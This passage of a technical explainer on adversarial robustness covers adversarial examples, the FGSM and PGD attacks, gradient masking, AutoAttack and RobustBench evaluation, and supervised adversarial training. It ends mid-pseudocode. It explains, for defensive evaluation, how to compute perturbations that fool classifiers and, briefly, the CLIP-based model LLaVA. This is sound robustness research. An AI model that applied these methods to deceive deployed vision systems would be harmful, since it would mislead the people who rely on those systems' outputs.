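# Adversarial training for image classifiers: the supervised recipe, its costs, and training without labels

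## What a robust image classifier is asked to do

Adversarial training makes an image classifier resist small, deliberate changes to its input by training it on images with such changes. It is the most widely used defence against such attacks. The standard recipe requires the correct label for every training image. Several later methods require fewer labels or none, and the best known starts from a network already trained to match images with captions. All of these methods build on ordinary classifier training.

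An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. Take a colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture amounts to a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier passes this list x through layers of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in them, the weights θ, and returns a score sₖ for each class k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

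p(k | x) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. For an image x with correct label y the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x). It comes to 0.11 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and to 2.3 when it gives 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss, which states for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Ordinary training moves all the weights a short way against the gradient,

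θ ← θ − α ∇θ L(θ, x, y),

where α is a small step size, and repeats this over batch after batch of labelled images.

The same calculation, carried back one more step, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Ordinary training doesn't use this gradient, but an attacker can hold the weights fixed and move the pixels with it instead of against it, which raises the loss on that image. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes the early attacks as training gradients applied to the input.

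Most measurements in this field come from three public datasets. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, with 600 pictures each. ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution. The earliest experiments also used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

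### The discovery of adversarial examples

Attacks that alter an input to get it past a trained model are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to work from 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* how easily such attacks fool deep image classifiers, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient-based method the same year.

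Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified image x, picked a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

Here f returns the predicted class, ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps all n pixel values within the valid range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so the researchers approximated a solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for class l with a general-purpose optimiser (L-BFGS), and searching over the weighting. This worked on every image they tried, in every network. The altered photographs they printed for AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, look the same as the originals, but AlexNet classifies all the altered ones as ostriches.

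The MNIST experiments are evidence against general sensitivity to noise as the explanation. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

The examples also partly carried over from one network to another. The researchers split the MNIST training set in two and trained networks on the separate halves. They computed image changes that fooled a network trained on the first half, then scaled them up to a standard deviation of 0.1. A network of the same design trained on the second half got 43% of the changed images wrong, compared with 2.7% for images with random noise of equal size. At the original, smaller strength, the error rates were 5.9% for the computed changes and 2.4% for noise, so a good part of each change was specific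 to the network it came from.

### Many small changes in one direction

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in improbable pockets, scattered through the space of images as the rational numbers are among the reals. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed something simpler. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum w·x. Adding a perturbation η to the image shifts the result by w·η. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the most damaging choice is to move every one of them by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, so η = ε sign(w). With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the shift is

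w·η = εmn.

The limit ε stays the same as images get larger, but the shift grows with n. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, all weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum moves by 0.96. Random noise is a poor attack because pixel changes of the same size but with random signs mostly cancel, typically moving the sum by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers favour components that behave almost linearly, because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as linear close to the image and took the signs from its pixel gradient. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

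x′ = x + ε sign(∇x L(θ, x, y)).

The attack needs only one gradient computation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that in practice the attacker also clips the result to the valid pixel range. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a deep maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. In the FGSM paper's ImageNet example, a change about as small as the finest step an 8-bit image can record changed the label given by the large classifier GoogLeNet. FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for a linear model but only approximates it for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps, usually does more damage to deep networks.

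The best evidence for the linear account is that such a crude method works at all. The account also helps explain why adversarial images transfer between models, since models trained for the same task end up with similar weights and therefore similar weak directions. When a deep MNIST network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

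The cause of adversarial examples is still unsettled. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), as summarised in *Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2020), attributed them to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can flip. A network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism and suspect superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combined the two ideas in a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 features that Elimadi had made weak, which is not very surprising because the strong ones had thirty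 times their amplitude. Nobody knows yet whether real image networks behave the same way. The training methods work the same whichever explanation is right.

### What the attacker may do

An attacker without limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, and a classifier that answered "truck" would be correct. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The definition in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) requires that a human would still classify the changed image correctly. No formula expresses this condition, so researchers cap the size of the change δ at a perturbation budget ε, small enough that the true label should stay the same.

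Two measures of size are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ℓ∞ budgets are often written as fractions of 255. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anything from 0 to 11. The green and blue values of that pixel, and all the values of every other pixel, can also change by up to 8 at the same time.

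An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes to all pixel values. The customary budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 allows an attacker to change one value by 127 levels, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ allowance of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over that limit. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which norm and ε it refers to.

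The usual budgets are those of the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). In the ℓ∞ norm, they are 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors then spot nearly every attacked image. But an attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it too, and NIST records that Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods. More fundamentally, Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resisting small ℓp changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. For example, a model may withstand changes of up to 8/255 and still misread a road sign with a few stickers on it.

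The standard assumption is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. Outsiders more often have only black-box access, but a defender who wants to know the worst case has to test against white-box attacks.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Testers can't check every perturbation, and Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks. Testers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a stronger attack might cause more errors, so a weak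 attack can make a model seem more robust than it is.

AutoAttack, the common test, addresses this by running four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on clean images.

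### Encoders, embeddings and CLIP

Most classifiers have two parts. All the layers except the last form an encoder, which turns an image into a vector called its embedding, and the last layer computes class scores from that vector. This division lets one encoder serve many tasks, each with its own last layer.

CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built at OpenAI, replaces the last layer with text. It has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ that map into the same space, and it learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A batch of N pairs allows N² combinations of an image with a text. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) for the N true pairs and lowers it for all the others. To classify a picture, one writes a sentence tₖ for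 each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and picks the class whose sentence lies closest:

prediction = arg maxₖ cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)).

This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on the dataset's labelled images, although its 400 million image-caption pairs may well include the same kinds of object. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network that was trained on them. The CLIP model did much worse on specialised images such as satellite photographs and German traffic signs.

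A classifier that replaces the last layer with text can still be attacked. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) treats the cosine similarities as class scores, so cross-entropy applies as before and its gradient with respect to the pixels can be computed through the image encoder. Attacks on the encoder also affect models that rely on it. LLaVA, a language model that takes in images through CLIP's encoder, had its score on a captioning benchmark fall from 115.5 to 3.1 under perturbations of 4/255.

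### Where labels enter

A label can play a part at four points, and a method may use it at some and not at others.

| Step | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Raise the loss on the true class | Push the embedding away from its original position, or the prediction away from the model's first answer |
| Weight update | Lower the loss on the true class | Pull the attacked image's embedding back to the original position |
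| Final classifier | Fit a last layer to labelled images | Compare the image with class names through a text encoder |
| Test | Count correct answers | No substitute |

FGSM as written above needs the label y, but attacks in general do not. Bai and colleagues define an adversarial example without labels, as one where f(x + δ) differs from f(x), the model's prediction on the clean image. Ordinary training without labels does not by itself make a model robust. Szegedy and colleagues attacked a network that had learned from about 10 million YouTube images without labels and had only a small car detector on top. Changes that were hard to see made it miss the cars.

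Radford and colleagues remark that earlier methods for learning from images with text had been called unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, though all did much the same thing. For robust versions of CLIP, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) distinguishes supervised from unsupervised methods by what guides the attack and the weight update. Supervised methods use the text embeddings of the classes to guide both. In unsupervised methods, the attack distorts the image's original embedding and the update tries to preserve it. An encoder trained with an unsupervised method may still need a list of class names when it is used for classification, and measuring its accuracy requires labelled images.

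## Finding the worst perturbation with projected gradient descent

In a deep network, the gradient varies as the pixel values change, so FGSM's single step in one direction may stop raising the loss partway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack for testing models and for producing the images to train them on.

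### The algorithm

The attacker holds the weights θ fixed and looks for the change δ with the highest loss:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

PGD searches for it as follows.

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the loss for the true label y, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
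3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Where a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set it to the nearest value that the budget permits. This is the projection.
5. Clip any value below 0 or above 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.
7. Start again from a new random point, as often as the tester can afford. The attack succeeds if any of the runs produces a wrong class.

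Steps 2 to 5 fit in one line,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇x L(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where xᵗ is the image after t steps and Π stands for the projection and clipping. The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up. Each step costs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Gradient sizes vary greatly across images and networks. Taking the sign removes that variation, so the attacker can choose α in units of pixel brightness. Projection is easy in the ℓ∞ norm because each value can be clipped separately to its permitted interval. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shortens δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

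### A worked example with three pixels

This example uses an image of three pixel values, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.70), and a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −1. The classifier predicts the positive class when its score, s = w·x + b, is above zero. The true class is positive, so the two-class cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). This loss rises as the score falls, so the pixel gradient has the opposite signs to the weights (negative, positive, negative). The perturbation limit ε is 0.10 and the step size α is 0.04. The search starts from the original image to keep the arithmetic simple.

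| Step | Image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.20, 0.70) | 0.15 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.24, 0.66) | 0.01 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.28, 0.62) | −0.13 |
| 3 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.60) | −0.20 |

Each full step lowers the score by 0.04 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.14, and the prediction flips on the second step. A third full step would reach (0.38, 0.32, 0.58), which is 0.12 from the original in every pixel. The projection pulls each value back to a distance of 0.10, so the score stops at −0.20 instead of −0.27. Any further step ends at the same point.

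For a linear classifier there is a formula to check this against. The lowest score within the budget is

s − ε Σ|wᵢ| = 0.15 − 0.10 × 3.5 = −0.20,

so PGD has found the true worst case. As with any linear model, FGSM would have found it in one step. The same formula gives the budget at which the prediction flips, 0.15 / 3.5, or about 0.043. With ε = 0.04 the lowest reachable score is 0.01, and the classifier is robust on this image. Deep networks have no such formula, and a tester can't tell directly whether PGD has reached the worst case or stopped short of it.

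### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A random start may put a pixel value at one edge of its interval when the worst case is at the other. The value must then change by 2ε, so the step size times the number of steps should be at least 2ε. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255. They took seven steps in training, enough to cover 14 of the interval's 16 brightness levels, and 20 in their hardest test. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, they took 40 steps of 0.01.

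If the steps are too large, the search jumps over peaks in the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 networks, with and without momentum (carrying over part of the previous move). Steps of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, and ε/4 is now a common choice. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used this step size with 20 steps and three restarts on small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing, and the loss stopped rising before the last step.

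In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend checking the number of steps by doubling it. If the attack then breaks more images, the original number was too small. They expect 100 to 1,000 steps to be enough at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, though they cite a case that took a million. They also advise at least ten random starts. They argue against limiting the attack to save compute, because hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

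Extra steps are often wasted, though. With a fixed step size and no momentum, the next image depends only on the current one, so a run that returns to an earlier image will loop forever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that this happens often on images on which the attack fails. In a typical loop, the search alternates between two points on the edge of the permitted region, one on each side of the direction it is meant to follow.

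Doldo and colleagues stopped each run as soon as a perturbed image repeated. On 12 adversarially trained networks, this gave the same robust accuracy as running up to 1,000 steps, with up to 96% fewer gradient computations. On two CIFAR-100 networks, runs rarely looped, and the reduction was under 2%. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps. Once a run is looping, only changing the starting point, step size or loss can help.

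Running PGD from new starting points can strengthen the attack. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 57.4% robust accuracy under a standard PGD test. Using 100 steps lowered that to 57.2%, while 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images, so the comparison is rough. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, robust accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 91.8% after one run of 100 steps, 90.4% after 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps. The 20 runs of 40 steps took eight times the computation of the single 100-step run.

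Restarts help most against networks trained for robustness, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), because they let the attack explore more of the permitted region. The runs have to be scored together, counting an image as broken if any run breaks it. If two runs each break 40% of the images, with no overlap, robust accuracy is at most 20%, but either run alone would put it at 60%.

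### PGD as a stand-in for other attacks

The loss of a deep network has many peaks within the budget, and each PGD run climbs only the one near its starting point. If some peaks were far higher than the rest, a network could pass a PGD test and still be easy to fool. Mądry and colleagues looked for such peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off.

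The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But the runs did not all reach the same peak. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and their directions were nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

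From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a code counts as secure if no feasible amount of computation can break it, even though a solution exists. They acknowledged that a high, isolated maximum of the loss could exist without PGD finding it.

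The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. The public version of their CIFAR-10 model had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, and Croce and Hein's much more varied set of attacks lowered it to 44.04%. Similar losses can still produce different classifications, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the answer for an image near the boundary between two classes. This is why restarts kept causing more MNIST images to be misclassified. The conjecture also assumes that the gradients are usable, which is not true of many defences.

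### Weak attacks and masked gradients

A weak attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255. It classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, but seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

PGD can also fail when the computed gradient is zero. Multiplying the weights and bias of the three-pixel classifier by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, because every score keeps its sign, so it still misclassifies the image (0.40, 0.30, 0.60). But the score of the original image is now 150, and the probability of the true class is so close to 1 that a computer working at ordinary precision rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to exactly zero. PGD started from the original image never moves, so the classifier passes the test.

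Researchers call this gradient masking, and it also happens in real networks. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues and found that almost every gradient entry was zero, which made the attack ineffective. When they divided the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any predictions, the same attack worked far better.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose white-box robustness was supported by experiments but not proved. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The masking took three forms, and each required a different attack.

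Some defences have no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forward as designed, but in the backward pass they replaced the encoding's jumps with smooth ramps to get an approximate gradient. With a budget of 0.031, their attack reduced accuracy from the published 50% to 0%. It reduced the accuracy of a version that combined the encoding with adversarial training from 80% to 30%, well below the roughly 50% achieved by adversarial training without the encoding.

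Other defences add randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run misleads the attacker about the next. One resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought a broader attack was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

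The remaining form arises when a defence puts a long computation in front of the classifier, and the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation through that computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean each image before classification. An attack with approximate gradients reduced its accuracy from the published 46% to 9%.

Adversarial training with PGD was among the nine defences, and Athalye and colleagues found no gradient masking in it. Their attacks could not reduce its accuracy below the level Mądry and colleagues had reported. This result was a major reason it became the standard defence.

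### AutoAttack

After 2018 most researchers knew about gradient masking, but their test results still depended on how well they tuned their attacks. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, to remove this tuning.

The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Its step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted interval. With the usual 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it resumes from the best image so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one.

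The second part runs the same search with a loss that rescaling can't mask, the difference of logits ratio ("logits" is another name for the class scores):

DLR = −(s_y − maxₖ≠y sₖ) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎).

Here s_y is the score of the true class, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time, and tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

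FAB, the third part, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, rather than maximizing the loss within the budget. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as locally flat, and also tries nine targets. The last part, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the class scores toward a misclassification, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

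Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why the mixture matters. The networks come from Mądry, Atzmon, Xiao and Pang, each with colleagues. The perturbation budget is 8/255 or very slightly less, and all figures are percentage accuracies.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
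| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

On the Mądry network, the three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other. On the Pang network, the cross-entropy attack hardly works, while the DLR attack fools it on every image. FAB fails completely on the Xiao network, where Square Attack does best even though it uses the least information.

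AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks from published defences. For the remaining network, its figure was 0.03 points higher. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The DLR attack was the most reliable component, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same network, while the cross-entropy attack was once 89 points behind.

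Doldo and colleagues dispute the advantage of an adaptive step, reporting that fixed-step PGD often matches or beats Auto-PGD. Their comparison is open to doubt because their Auto-PGD run left a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues with 69.35% robust accuracy, whereas Croce and Hein's run had left it with 61.74%, using the same loss and a fifth of the iterations. Their results for PGD itself are more convincing. It came within one percentage point of the full AutoAttack result on all but one of the ImageNet networks they tested, although the gap reached seven points on CIFAR-100.

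### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack so that results from different papers would be comparable. It soon included more than 120 evaluations and over 80 downloadable models. The organisers run the test themselves. A new entry needs a public paper and the trained weights. Without the weights, it can stay only temporarily and is marked "unverified".

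RobustBench accepts only models that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time, and do not run an optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude thermometer encoding and random resizing, for instance. Croce and colleagues concede that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can help, but no standard test works reliably on the excluded models.

If another attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows that result in a separate column of best known results. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result. The Xiao network was the reason for this warning. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced the network's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

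All these figures are upper bounds on robustness. Certified methods give lower bounds by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change a prediction, but they often understate robustness so much that RobustBench leaves them out. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises, which would make figures for large photographs less certain than those for CIFAR-10. Even so, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits its popularity to its fixed settings, convergence checks and variety of attacks.

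### Signs of a faulty evaluation

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five that point to masked gradients:

- A one-step attack breaks more images than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. With thermometer encoding, images made to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
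- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't break more images.
- Some images survive an attack with no limit on the perturbation.

Mądry and colleagues give an example of the last kind of error. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the right label. An earlier paper that tested only against FGSM had nonetheless reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel.

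The absence of these signs proves much less than their presence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, and argued that the signs miss some cases of masking, particularly in networks that inject random noise. Smooth-looking attack curves aren't proof either. Durgule recorded the loss and gradient directions at every PGD step and found them similar for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The step at which the prediction first went wrong separated the networks better. Durgule tested only one small architecture on one dataset, but the result is enough to show that such curves can't replace counting the images that the attack causes the network to misclassify.

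Adding more attacks helps only if they differ. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that attacks closely related to PGD are unlikely to give very different results. Carlini and colleagues place more emphasis on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for a particular defence after studying how it works.

AutoAttack can miss weaknesses that an attack designed for a particular defence finds. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that gives each class a second, "dummy" output. Training steers attacked images into the dummy output of their true class, and the classifier then maps that output back to the correct class. AutoAttack lowers the true class's score, so it tends to push an image into that dummy output, where the image is still classified correctly. DAWA lowers both scores at once. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255,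 the defence's robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA.

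## Training on attacked images with labels

The supervised recipe runs PGD inside the training loop. For each batch of labelled images, it computes perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues wrote both steps as a single problem,

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the worst loss within the budget instead of the loss on the clean image. Statisticians have studied such min–max problems since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. An earlier defence, training on FGSM images, amounts to solving the same problem with a linear approximation of the inner loss.

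A low value of this objective implies robustness. If the worst cross-entropy loss for an image is below 0.69, the true class keeps a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so the classifier always labels the image correctly. But PGD may not find the worst loss, so a low training loss suggests robustness but doesn't prove it.

### Danskin's theorem

A change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that a training step can ignore this dependence. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which it can. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of one image can cause. Suppose that the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and that a single perturbation δ* causes the highest loss. Then

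∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

One can find the worst perturbation, treat the attacked image as ordinary training data, and take the usual gradient.

For the three-pixel classifier from the previous section, the lowest score within the budget is w·x + b − ε Σ|wᵢ|. Its derivative with respect to wᵢ is xᵢ − ε sign(wᵢ), which is pixel i of the attacked image (0.40, 0.30, 0.60). The attacked image scores −0.20, which gives the true class a probability of 0.45, so the loss gradient is −0.55 times the attacked image for the weights and −0.55 for the bias. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 gives w = (2.022, −0.984, 0.533) and b = −0.945. This raises the worst score from −0.20 to −0.11 and the clean image's score from 0.15 to 0.24.

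Neural networks violate the theorem's conditions in three ways. Most use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) and have a kink at zero, so the gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires an optimal perturbation. A suboptimal perturbation can produce a gradient of zero, which stops the weights from updating.

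PGD is guaranteed to find only a local peak. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still holds for a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point, so the update helps against an attacker confined to that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, and relies instead on training working well in practice.

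The most serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that updating the model against the loss gradient at any one of them lowers the highest loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which such an update raises it, whatever the learning rate. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarizes the argument, making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others of the same image.

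Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the worst loss, with loss gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Subtracting 0.1 times the first gradient from the weights lowers the first loss by 0.5 but raises the second by 0.1, so the worst loss goes up. One third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second is (0, 1), and subtracting 0.1 times that combination lowers both losses by 0.1. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on such combinations. On CIFAR-10, it was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster early in training. But PGD training gave better results for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, as most image classifiers do, and they report that current theory can't explain why.

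Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that alternating between attacks and model updates may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although a robust solution exists. The case for the recipe is therefore mainly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout training.

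### One training step

The following pseudocode processes one batch. It leaves out momentum, which most implementations add to the weight update.

```
given: weights θ, labelled images (x, y), budget ε,
       attack step α, number of attack steps K,
       learning rate r, weight decay d

x  ← randomly cropped and flipped x
x′ ← x + random values between −ε and ε
x′ ← clip x′ to [0, 1]

repeat K times:
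    g  ← gradient of L(θ, x′, y) with respect to x′
    x′ ← x′ + α · sign(g)
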